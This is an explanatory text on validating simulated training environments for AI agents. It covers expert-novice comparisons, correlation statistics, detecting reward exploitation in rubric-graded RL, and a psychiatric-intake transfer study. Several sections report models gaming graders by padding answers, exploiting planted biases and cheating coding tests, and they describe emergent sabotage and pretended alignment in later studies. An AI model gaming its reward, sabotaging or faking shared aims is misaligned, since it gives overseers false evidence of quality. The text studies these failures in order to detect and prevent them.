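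In their discussions, the simulated players hardly disagreed with one another, a problem that did not show up in the counts. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the team did. If Cirrus Sleep's board had this fault, an agent would never learn to deal with a director who opposes the German plan.

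*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and four crisis exercises from American universities. Each group of MBA students had played one country or organisation and chosen an economic, a security and a political action in each round. Six models got the same briefings and options. In the first round, they picked the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of decisions, depending on the model. In the second round, this fell to between 16% and 33%.

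Each decision offered three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students' choices between 17% and 33% of the time. The models may therefore have done no better than chance in the second round. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complicated.

There are also more mundane explanations. The wildfire exercise, which had the most agreement, had only one round, so the second-round average excludes it. The students also announced and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas the published prompt asks each model for both rounds' decisions in a single answer. Because the prompt doesn't include the first round's results, the models can't respond to them as the students did.

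The study also does not show how often two groups of students in the same role would have agreed. If they would have matched only 40% of the time, a model's 54% match rate would not be a shortfall. Solopova and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with people does not measure how good a strategy is. The participants were MBA students, so even perfect agreement would have shown only that a model plays like an MBA student.

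Whether a developer should want a model to agree with real experts depends on the model's role. A model that plays a rival firm or a German regulator should act as the real one would, including making the same mistakes. The agent that advises Cirrus Sleep should give good advice, so if most strategists recommend distributors too often, it should disagree with them.

### Experts against novices

Suppose ten experienced strategists average 0.8 in the German scenario and ten recent business graduates average 0.5. *Much ado about differences* (Cook, 2015) argues that such a gap adds little evidence that a test measures the intended skill, because experts and novices differ in many ways. For example, a test that measured grey hair would separate senior doctors from medical students very well. The strategists may have scored higher because they write more fluently, use the same jargon as the people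 who wrote the rubric, or have had more practice with long meetings, rather than because they have better strategic judgement.

Cook and Hatala describe a hypothetical suturing test that scores only sterile technique. Senior doctors are better than students at both skills, so they would still score higher, and the test's designers would think it measured suturing.

Despite this weakness, the comparison is very popular. Cook and Hatala report that 306 of 417 studies of medical simulations used it, and 138 of those offered no other evidence. Only 128 of the 417 compared the scores with a separate measure. *Learning to diagnose collaboratively*, which validates a simulation for medical students, relies largely on the same comparison but acknowledges the grey-hair objection.

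A clean separation between novices' and experts' scores does little to validate a simulator. On the wrist-fracture simulator in *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator*, every novice scored below the pass mark and every experienced surgeon above it. But the researchers had set the pass mark where the two groups' score curves crossed, so it was bound to separate them well. In practice, the simulator would need to distinguish between surgeons who are partway through training. Cook cites research on diagnostic tests which found that comparing known patients with healthy people overstated accuracy by a factor of three, and he expects the same problem in education.

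Mixing experts and novices can also make a score look more reliable than it is. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people:

reliability = real variance / (real variance + error variance)

Suppose that the real variance and the error variance are both 1 among strategists and also among graduates, so the reliability within each group is 0.5. If the strategists average 4 points more than the graduates, combining two groups of equal size adds 4 to the real variance and raises the reliability to 5/6, or 0.83. The score is no better than before at telling a good strategist from a mediocre one, even though the higher reliability would look good in a report.

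Cook also suggests looking for differences between groups that should score the same. If strategists who write in their second language score lower than equally successful native speakers, the score partly measures English. If strategists who have used similar software score higher, the score partly measures familiarity with such software.

### When the experts do badly

Comparing experts with novices is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and can reveal a problem with the simulation. If strategists do no better than graduates, something is wrong with the scenario, the score or the strategists, and training should wait until the developer knows which.

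In medical education, Cook notes that checklists for clinical reasoning failed to separate more advanced doctors from less advanced ones. This is likely because, as Cook and Hatala point out, checklists often reward thoroughness over the actions that show competence. A student who asks a patient thirty routine questions can outscore a specialist who asks only the five that matter.

A rubric for market entry could easily have the same fault. A strategist might see within ten minutes that Cirrus Sleep cannot afford to enter Germany, say so in a page, and lose points for not comparing distributors. A graduate who fills in every heading would score higher, so an agent trained on this reward would learn to do the same.

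Experts sometimes do worse because the task measures something they no longer need. In *Expert-Novice Differences in Memory*, students, residents and specialists in internal medicine read case histories, made diagnoses and then tried to remember the details. The students consistently remembered more than the specialists. A developer who used recall to measure diagnostic skill would wrongly rank the students above the specialists.

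To find the cause, the developer can first let the strategists practise with the software and play again. If their scores stay low, other strategists can compare the original strategists' recommendations with the graduates' without knowing who wrote them. If these judges prefer the strategists' work, the scoring is probably flawed. If they don't, the think-aloud sessions may show that the simulated market contradicts what the strategists know about real ones. The strategists may also be less skilled than their reputations suggest, which the developer should have checked before hiring them.

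### Business games and later careers

The most direct evidence is a link between people's scores in the simulation and their real performance, known as criterion validity. Past performance is quicker to use. The developer could invite strategists with a record of scored forecasts or completed market entries and see whether those with better records score higher in the simulation. Performance after the simulation is more convincing evidence, because nobody can have designed the scenario around results that don't yet exist.

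Business schools have used simulated companies for decades, and a few researchers have tracked the players' later careers. Wolfe and Roberts (1983), in *A Longitudinal Study of the External Validity of a Business Management Game*, had 142 final-year students each run a company against seven others for ten weekly rounds. Five years later, 82 of them reported their salaries and promotions. Students who had done better in the game tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 depending on how success in the game was measured. The correlations with promotions and salary growth were weaker and not statistically significant.

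A correlation of 0.27 means that game results account for about 7% of the variation in salaries. That is fairly impressive for half of one course, but the correlation doesn't show that the game measured business judgement. Game results also correlated with university grades, at 0.32 to 0.47. When the researchers combined several predictors of salary, grades in the student's main subject and scores on an English test predicted salary more strongly than game results did. Diligent students may have done well at everything, and they had good reason to work at the game because it decided 55% of the course grade.

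An earlier study by Norris and Snyder, which Wolfe and Roberts describe, found no relationship between game results and careers. Wolfe and Roberts attribute this to the simplicity of the game and to students playing in teams, which meant that nobody measured individual performance. These objections are reasonable, although Wolfe and Roberts had themselves found the opposite.

Wolfe and Roberts later ran their own study of teams, *Peer Group Indicators of the External Validity of Business Games* (1992). In it, 159 students played in groups of four or five and then ranked their teammates on qualities such as leadership, influence and likely career success. Five years later, the researchers had data on 142 of them. The average ranking correlated at 0.22 with income and 0.32 with promotions, but not with job satisfaction.

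Fellow students' opinions predicted careers about as well as profits in the game did. This suggests that watching how someone works with others in a simulation can be as informative as the final result. But the students' rankings may also reflect charm or confidence, which help people get promoted whether or not they make good decisions.

Salary and promotion are poor measures of judgement. They depend on the industry, the city and luck, and many of the students in the second study left work for a time to take further degrees. For strategists, scored forecasts or blind reviews of their past advice would be better measures.

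Even a strong correlation among people might not hold for an AI agent. A person who notices that Cirrus Sleep's accounts leave out returned goods has probably learned to do so at work, along with many other skills that the scenario doesn't test. Her score can predict her performance because people who have one of these skills usually have the others. But training might teach an AI agent to look for missing returns in Cirrus Sleep's files and nothing else, so the developer still has to test the trained agent on real work.

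### The trouble with twenty experts

A developer would do well to recruit 20 strategists with usable records. Suppose their scores in the simulation correlate at 0.5 with those records. To find the uncertainty in a correlation r from n people, statisticians transform it:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.5, z is 0.549. With 20 people, the standard error is 1/√17, or 0.243, so the 95% interval for z is 0.549 ± 0.475, or 0.074 to 1.025. Converting these limits back to correlations gives 0.07 and 0.77.

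The simulation might therefore be an excellent guide to real performance or almost useless. More experts narrow the range, but slowly:

| Experts | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 220 | 0.39 to 0.59 |

Weaker relationships are even harder to study. With 20 experts, a correlation below about 0.44 is not statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.27, as in the business game, a study would need about 105 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. The business game's own estimate, based on 82 people, is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.46.

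Noisy measurements make matters worse, because they lower the correlation that a study can expect to find:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of record)

If the true correlation is 0.6 but the score and the record each have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.3. A strategist's record of a dozen market entries is likely to be at least this noisy, because so much depends on luck. The developer can make the simulation score more reliable by having each strategist play several different scenarios, which raises the expected correlation. If 20 strategists play ten scenarios each, the sample size for the analysis is still 20, not 200.

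Choosing only outstanding strategists also makes the score hard to test. If they are all about equally good, their performance varies little, and its correlation with the score may be close to zero even if the score predicts performance well across the whole profession. The panel should include strategists with average and poor records, though they may be harder to recruit.

With so few people, the results can reveal a serious failure but can't establish that the simulation is valid. If the strategists with the best records come last in the simulation, the developer should find out why before training anything on it. If they come first, that is encouraging, and the developer should publish the interval along with the correlation. Developers could also use the same scenarios and combine their panels, which is probably the only realistic way to reach 200 strategists.

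## Detecting exploitation of the reward during training

An environment can pass every earlier check and still fail once training starts. The validators tested it on the behaviour of strategists, graduates and an agent that had not yet trained there. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that none of them produced.

Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 includes a table of meaningless "risk scores" that the grader rewards as careful analysis. A validator who reads 200 recommendations has an 82% chance of seeing no such table, but one training pass through 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each, will produce about 16 of them. GRPO can amplify even a tiny benefit from the table because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If the attempt with the table scores 0.51 and the other 15 all score 0.50, its advantage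 is √15, or about 3.9, the same as if it had scored 0.90. Rewards in real groups are seldom this uniform, but a flaw that looks negligible during validation can still affect what the agent learns.

When a grader accepts a table of risks in place of a real analysis, the fault may lie in the grader, if the rubric asks for the analysis, or in the rubric, if it asks only for a table. The developer needs to know which, because a better grader would still accept the table if the rubric is at fault.

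### How much of the new credit is undeserved

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, studied the two faults separately. They trained a small, old model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. In each subject they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three newer models that took no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference between their score and the training reward came from the graders.

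The researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 25 training iterations. At each checkpoint they looked only at the criteria for which the training grader had just started to give credit:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

For the German decision, two successive checkpoints might compare like this:

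| Criterion | Weight | Training grader, before | Training grader, now | Reference judges, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates first-year sales, with a range | 3 | no | yes | all accept |
| Compares other ways of entering | 3 | no | yes | all reject |
| States what would change the recommendation | 2 | no | yes | two of three reject |
| Names the main German rivals | 2 | yes | yes | all reject |

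The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 8. Only the comparison of ways to enter, which has a weight of 3, counts as exploited, so the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The criterion about rivals doesn't count because the grader had already credited it, and the one about changing the recommendation doesn't count because one judge accepts it.

| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
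| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Using a larger model didn't help. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run on models two and four times the size, still with the weak grader, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The level of the rate is hard to interpret because a grader's random errors also raise it. If an agent fails 100 criteria and the grader wrongly passes 5% of them at random, about five will be newly credited at each checkpoint. If the agent also makes 20 real improvements, five of the 25 new credits are false, a rate of 20%, even though the agent hasn't learned to exploit the grader. The strong grader's steady 15–21% may be largely due to such errors. A rising rate is more worrying, though it may rise partly because the agent is making fewer real improvements.

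HealthBench, a separate test that scores health answers against physician-written rubrics, suggests that training with the weak grader eventually made the model worse. The model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

### Three common grading errors

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in all 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of error were about equally common.

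| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts part of a criterion that has several parts | 36% | The criterion asks for the costs and risks of a distributor, and the agent gives only the costs |
| The grader treats something as stated when the agent only implied it | 35% | The agent rejects buying a brand without giving a reason, and the grader infers one |
| The grader accepts something that is merely related | 29% | The criterion asks about demand for pillows, and the agent discusses spending on furniture |

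The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A developer can therefore use either kind of grader to look for these errors before training. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones should prevent some of them, and so should requiring the grader to quote the passage that earns the credit.

### A strong grader with an incomplete rubric

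Even with the strong grader, the disagreement described earlier between judges with and without the rubric was large. On 500 medical questions, the reference judges preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric, but the original model's 78.4% of the time when they didn't. Without the rubric, they also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
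|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors and other faults. Nobody can list every way an answer might mislead, whereas listing what a good one should contain is easy. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and met more of the criteria for including things (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those for avoiding faults.

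The disagreement was weaker on HealthBench, where the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, but Mahmoud and colleagues used them only for testing, so the result doesn't show that training on them would have been safer.

The judges without a rubric also had instructions in their prompt to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. A model that had learned to write long answers was always likely to lose under those instructions. They are a sensible description of good medical advice, but they still reflect someone's opinion of what matters.

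No doctor compared the two models' answers. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the judges against experts' labels of whether other answers met individual criteria. In medicine, the reference judges' macro F1 was between 0.797 and 0.809, compared with 0.802 for the strong training grader and 0.763 for the weak one. The strong grader therefore matched the experts about as closely as the judges checking it did, so when they disagreed, the judges may have been wrong. The labelled answers also came from older models that had not been trained against these graders, so the check provides little evidence about answers that exploit a grader. Each training set-up ran only once. The study gives developers a strong reason to ask experts which answers are better, but it doesn't show which answers the experts would prefer.

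### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a grader has or when the agent begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting the bias themselves. Their system, CHERRL, uses

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

An AI judge applies the rubric to give the clean score, which runs from 0 to 1. A second AI judge sets b to 1 if it finds a chosen feature in the answer, and to 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a fixed format, a kindly tone and praise of the answer itself. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each of these biases on medical questions and instruction-following tasks.

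The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the other two, it probably produced the feature too rarely to learn that it raised the reward. Exploitation began as early as step 68, for a kindly tone in medical answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in instruction-following. A developer who sees no exploitation in the first 100 steps therefore can't assume that none will appear later. Exploitation tended to begin sooner when good answers already contained the feature early in training, since the model then learned the feature along with the real skill. A smaller bias only delayed the problem. Cutting the bonus for particular words in medical answers from 1.0 to 0.3 delayed the start from step 70 to step 133.

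Training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 when the reward had no planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 when the reward favoured self-praise. Several of the models that had learned to exploit a bias still did as well as the original model on Arena-Hard, a general test with an AI judge, so a general benchmark can miss this kind of damage.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads training logs, without the clean score, and estimates when exploitation began. It detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which read three answers and the model's reasoning at each of 16 fixed steps, missed exploitation in three of the six runs. Because all six runs contained exploitation, the test doesn't show how often either monitor would raise a false alarm.

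A planted preference for a phrase is much easier to recognise than a grader's preference for plausible but shallow strategy. The clean score was also assigned by an AI. Two of the researchers checked it by hand at 24 sampled steps, and their scores differed from it by 0.095 on average. This is reassuring about the rubric scores, but the check does not cover anything the rubric left out.

### Dropping criteria at random

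A fixed rubric gives the agent the same target at every step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion is rewarded every time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried ignoring a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all 16 attempts at a task on the same remaining criteria to keep GRPO's comparison fair, and always used the full rubric for tests.

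Every 20 steps, the training grader (GPT-4o-mini again) and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters:

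| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | about half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | none | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | about half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping near step 200 without dropout would have produced a much better model (about 67%) than continuing to step 600 with dropout (about 53%). In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric remained.

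Nearly all these results come from single training runs. In the one exception, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 23.2% on medical questions without dropout. Dropping half the criteria gave 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, so the gain disappeared when the run was repeated. The seven-point gain in science is larger than this variation, but it needs repeating too.

Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together. If a rubric states a requirement twice and each copy independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time, and any surviving copy keeps rewarding the same trick. Dropping them together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping them separately. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the model and subject with repeated runs, and in the earlier pair of runs, separate dropping scored 1.1 points higher.

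Dropout takes few enough resources to be worth trying, as long as the developer never drops rules such as the ban on invented market research. But it can't reward a quality that the rubric doesn't mention.

### Effects on other tasks

Learning to exploit a reward may also change how an agent behaves elsewhere. Anthropic reported this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025). According to a summary in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a model that learned to cheat in coding environments then misbehaved in some unrelated tests, for example by engaging in sabotage and pretending to share its trainers' aims. Some countermeasures reduced these effects.

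*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. Four open models were trained on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, but all four still learned to use them under most settings. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the loopholes, and two of the four then learned to use them.

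Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the version with documents, when tested on whether it would frame a colleague, the smallest model misbehaved in 65% of tests in one run and 39% in another. Across all the misbehaviour tests, those two runs averaged 13% and 10%, and a larger model from the same family averaged about 6%. The documents had already increased misbehaviour in two of the four models before reward training, so exploiting the reward can't be the only cause. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a possible remedy by training a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

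These experiments involved programming, where cheating can mean making a program quit before the tests run. Tricks that seem much more innocent, such as padding a recommendation to the board of Cirrus Sleep, may also lead to worse behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also describes research in which training on many low-stakes tricks led to new kinds of reward hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that a trick for one task can grow into a general habit of pursuing whatever an evaluator rewards. The evidence is too mixed to predict what would happen to a strategy agent, so the developer's monitoring should include some unrelated tests of honesty.

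### What to monitor

Before training, the developer should set aside about 100 tasks, a grader from a different model family, and a group of strategists who did not write the rubric. During training, the routine could be:

1. Every 25 steps, save a checkpoint and have the agent attempt the reserved tasks.
2. Have the training grader and the held-out grader apply the full rubric, and record both scores and the exploitation rate.
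3. Use a program to track length, headings, stock phrases and self-praise. In the science runs without dropout, every late answer reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.
4. Read the complete logs of the highest-scoring attempts, and compare them with earlier ones.
5. At about four fixed checkpoints, ask the strategists to compare whole recommendations from the current agent with those from the original agent and the best earlier checkpoint. They should not see the rubric or know which agent wrote what, and they should have access to the company's files to check facts.

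The combination of results helps to locate the fault:

| Training grader's score | Held-out grader's score | Strategists prefer | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stalls or falls | Earlier version | The training grader |
| Rises | Rises | Earlier version | The rubric |
| Rises | Rises | Current version | None visible in the recommendations |

Even when everyone prefers the current version, the agent may be exploiting the simulated people. It might have discovered that the German distributor accepts any price after three refusals, and then written an excellent report about a deal that would be impossible in reality. This would be visible only in the logs. The studies of rubric training described here do not cover this problem, because their models answered questions and did not negotiate with anyone.

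When a developer finds a trick, they should search the intermediate checkpoints for when it began. One of the log-reading agents that Wang and colleagues tried compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It dated the start of exploitation to step 631, but exploitation had begun around step 116.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a further signal that needs no second grader. The agent writes some answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer calculates

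gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

One method compares how likely the agent is to write the same answers with and without seeing the rubric. The gap is normally negative, because the answers are less likely without the rubric, and it approaches zero as the agent learns to write that way unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference judges' highest score, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or near the end and gave no warning. But the method treats answers written to the rubric as the ideal, so it can't detect a fault in the rubric itself.

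### When to stop

The developer should write the stopping rule before training, since it is tempting to explain away a bad result while the reward is still rising. A reasonable rule would pause training if either of these things happens:

- The held-out grader's score stays below its best for three checkpoints in a row while the training reward rises.
- Strategists prefer the best earlier version in at least 60 of 100 comparisons.

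If the two versions were equally good, strategists would favour the earlier one that strongly about 3% of the time by chance. Over four rounds, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 11%, so the developer should confirm the result with another 100 comparisons before abandoning the run. If each comparison takes an hour, four rounds against the best earlier version alone need 400 hours of strategists' time. A developer who can't get that much time could hold fewer rounds, but shouldn't replace the strategists with another AI judge and call the result expert preference.

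Once the developer confirms the decline, they should return to the best earlier checkpoint and test it on new tasks, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably slightly inflated by chance. The held-out grader also becomes less independent each time the developer changes the training to raise the scores it gives, so it eventually needs replacing.

If training is to continue, the developer should first repair the grader, rubric or simulated person, then restart from a checkpoint saved before the trick appeared. Continuing from the latest version may not remove the trick. If all 16 attempts now contain the meaningless table of risk scores, a repaired grader will penalize them all equally for it, and GRPO will have no attempt without the table to reinforce.

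## Testing whether training carries over to real people and work

An agent can finish training without exploiting the grader and still give real companies no better advice than before. It may instead have learned how Cirrus Sleep keeps its files, how the simulated German distributor bargains, and what the rubric's authors like to read. Transfer is improvement outside the environment that results from training inside it, and a developer has to test for it separately.

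### What a fair test compares

The basic test compares the trained agent with the same model before training. Both need the same prompt, software tools and limit on reasoning length. If the trained agent also gets a better prompt, the comparison can't show whether the prompt or the training helped.

Both agents then work on the same new cases, in a setting that the environment's builders don't control. Other people should write the cases, supply the customers or colleagues, and decide how to score the results. If the people who built Cirrus Sleep also write the test, any mistaken belief they have about distributors will be in both the environment and the test, and the agent will get credit for learning it. Experts then rate the work without knowing which agent produced it.

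Because some cases are harder than others, it is best to compare the two agents on each case and look at the differences. A common summary is the standardised gain:

d_z = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

If the trained agent scores 1, 0, 2 and 1 points higher on four cases, the average difference is 1, the standard deviation is 0.82, and d_z is 1.22. A small but consistent gain can have a higher d_z than a large gain that varies widely from case to case.

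### Psychiatrists as patients and graders

Google DeepMind ran a test close to this design on an agent that conducts first interviews with psychiatric patients by text. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, used GRPO to train the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The agent had to take a history, list possible diagnoses and plan treatment. A second model played the patients, and their mood and truthfulness changed with the way the agent treated them. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded each finished interview:

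reward = 3 × clinical score − penalties

The clinical score ran from 0 to 1. The agent lost 3 points for recommending a dangerous treatment and 2 for inventing facts. A further penalty for long interviews began at 30 messages from the agent and reached its maximum of 1 point at 40.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the training patients. For each one, a program randomly drew a diagnosis, complaint, personality and background, partly from population statistics. The model then turned these into a full case in a format that clinicians had designed. Of 50,000 requests, 48,243 produced cases that passed automatic checks for contradictions, secrets revealed in the patient's opening words, and overlap with the test cases. Clinicians did not review these cases individually.

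The test cases got much more attention. Clinicians specified 128 of them, four for each combination of eight subject areas and four levels of difficulty, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them out. Three psychiatrists from a panel of 54 independently reviewed each case. They checked, among other things, whether the diagnosis fitted the symptoms, whether the treatment followed guidelines, and whether a real patient would hold back the same information as the simulated one. In the first round they approved 89 cases, sent 38 back for revision and rejected one. All 38 revised cases eventually passed, bringing the total to 127.

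In one example, an employer has sent Connor Bradley, a 27-year-old software developer, for psychiatric clearance. He sleeps an hour or two a night, trades shares at 3 a.m. and insists that he is fine. His symptoms are caused by a high dose of prednisone, which he takes for asthma. The agent must acknowledge his frustration and explain why it is asking before he will say when he started taking the drug. His blood pressure drugs could cause lithium, a common treatment for mania, to build up to a toxic level. The scoring checklist covers the prednisone and the lithium.

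The reviewers passed 96.2% of items, and their agreement was 0.93 on Gwet's AC1, an agreement statistic that stays high when nearly everything passes. Reviewers who passed items at random at that rate would have scored about 0.92. The 38 cases they sent back are better evidence than the agreement score that they read carefully.

For the main test, the researchers chose 60 of the 127 cases, and 32 psychiatrists played the patients from written role sheets. The same psychiatrist played a given patient both times, once with the trained agent and once with the original model, 48 hours apart. The order was random, and the psychiatrists didn't know which system they were talking to. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts against an answer key for each case. Each transcript had one grader, nobody graded both transcripts in a pair, and the graders didn't know the transcripts were paired.

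The trained agent got the higher total score in 46 of the 60 pairs, or 76.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 87%.

| Measure | Original model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill, from 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Good communication habits, as rated by the "patients" | 65.2% | 82.0% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |

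The largest gains were in history-taking, such as asking about past illnesses and other symptoms. Graders saw little improvement in how well the agent built a relationship with the patient (0.20 points, not statistically significant), and the patients' general ratings of their "doctor" rose only from 2.79 to 3.01, which could also be due to chance.

### What the trained agent still got wrong

The average clinical skill score of 3.04 is barely above "satisfactory". The trained agent's treatment plans fell short in more than half of the interviews and included something inappropriate in 11.7%. It left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of the 127 simulated interviews, down from 96.9% for the original model.

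Schmidgall and colleagues also built 256 especially difficult simulated cases from lists of risks that clinicians had agreed on using the Delphi method. In 33 of them (12.9%), the agent did not send a patient in acute danger for urgent care, often because the patient had hidden the crisis behind ordinary physical complaints. The original model failed in 30.5% of the cases. A filter that checks the agent's messages can't catch this kind of failure, because the agent never asked the necessary question.

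The agent also behaved differently with people. It sent a median of 16 messages per interview to simulated patients but 60 to the psychiatrists who played patients, and 165 in one case. In training, an interview of 60 messages would have received the maximum penalty for length. The original model's median was 8 with both kinds of patient. The two settings used different chat software, and the study didn't separate the effect of the software from that of the patients. Testing only in simulation would not have revealed that the agent might interview a real person for that long.

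### How independent the test was

Psychiatrists played the patients, and Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that psychiatrists may present symptoms in an unrealistically tidy way. I also object that the same team wrote the script. As in the simulator, the role sheets had a patient reveal a secret when the agent asked the right question or earned his trust.

The study replaced the actor and the grader but kept the script, so if real patients with mania don't open up after a sympathetic sentence, neither the training nor the test would reveal it.

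The study shows that training improved the model, but not how close the agent came to a competent psychiatrist, because no clinician took the agent's place for comparison. The study also did not compare the agent with a model trained on the rubric without simulated conversations, which might have learned to ask about past illnesses just as well. The result is therefore good evidence for the training programme as a whole, but weaker evidence for the simulated patients.

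### Three measurements of one improvement

The most useful part of the study for other developers is a comparison of three ways to measure the same improvement on the same 60 cases. In the first, psychiatrists played the patients and other psychiatrists graded the transcripts. In the second, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded those same transcripts. In the third, it graded new interviews in which the simulator played the patients, four for each case and agent. These are the standardised gains:

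| Part of the work | Human patient, human grader | Human patient, AI grader | AI patient, AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.71 | 1.48 | 2.11 |
| History-taking | 0.88 | 1.29 | 2.15 |
| Communication | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.83 |
| Diagnosis | 0.55 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| Treatment and management | 0.31 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Part of the rise in d_z from 0.71 to 1.48 can be explained by how graders were assigned. Different psychiatrists graded the two transcripts in each pair, so a strict grader might have scored one and a lenient grader the other. That makes the score differences vary more, which lowers d_z. The AI grader scored both transcripts, so its scores may reflect a similar gain with less noise.

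It may also have been too generous, because the same model supplied the reward in training and could have given credit for habits that its rewards had reinforced. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna graded the 127 simulated interviews instead, the trained agent's lead on the combined score fell from 0.270 to 0.165.

The rise from 1.48 to 2.11 is easier to interpret because the same AI grader produced both figures. On its scale from 0 to 1, the average gain was 0.21 with human patients and 0.34 with simulated ones. Both agents scored higher with simulated patients than with human ones, the trained agent by 0.23 and the original model by 0.10. Presumably some of what the trained agent had learned worked only on the simulator.

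The inflation also had different sources in different parts of the work. In communication, the gain doubled when simulated patients replaced human ones. In treatment and management, the change of patient made no difference, and all the inflation came with the change of grader. (The psychiatrists' figure there rests on a single question, so it is especially noisy.)

A developer would also want to know which cases the training helped with most. For each case, Schmidgall and colleagues compared the gain in full simulation with the gain the psychiatrists found. The correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.35). A large simulated gain on a case like Connor Bradley's would therefore have been almost useless for predicting whether psychiatrists saw a gain on it.

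Noise explains some of this. Each human figure rests on one conversation per agent and one grader per conversation, so even an excellent simulator would have fallen well short of a perfect correlation. But the psychiatrists' scores did contain information, since the gains they measured correlated at 0.40 with those the AI grader measured on the same transcripts. When the AI grader scored conversations with both human and simulated patients, the gains in the two settings correlated at only 0.14, which suggests that much of the mismatch arose in the conversations rather than in the grading.

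The psychiatrists preferred the original model in 14 of the 60 pairs, and the AI grader preferred the trained agent in all 14. A developer using the grader to find cases that training had made worse would have missed these 14.

Yet training in this simulator worked. Errors about individual patients can largely cancel out over tens of thousands of cases, but not when measuring the gain on a single case.

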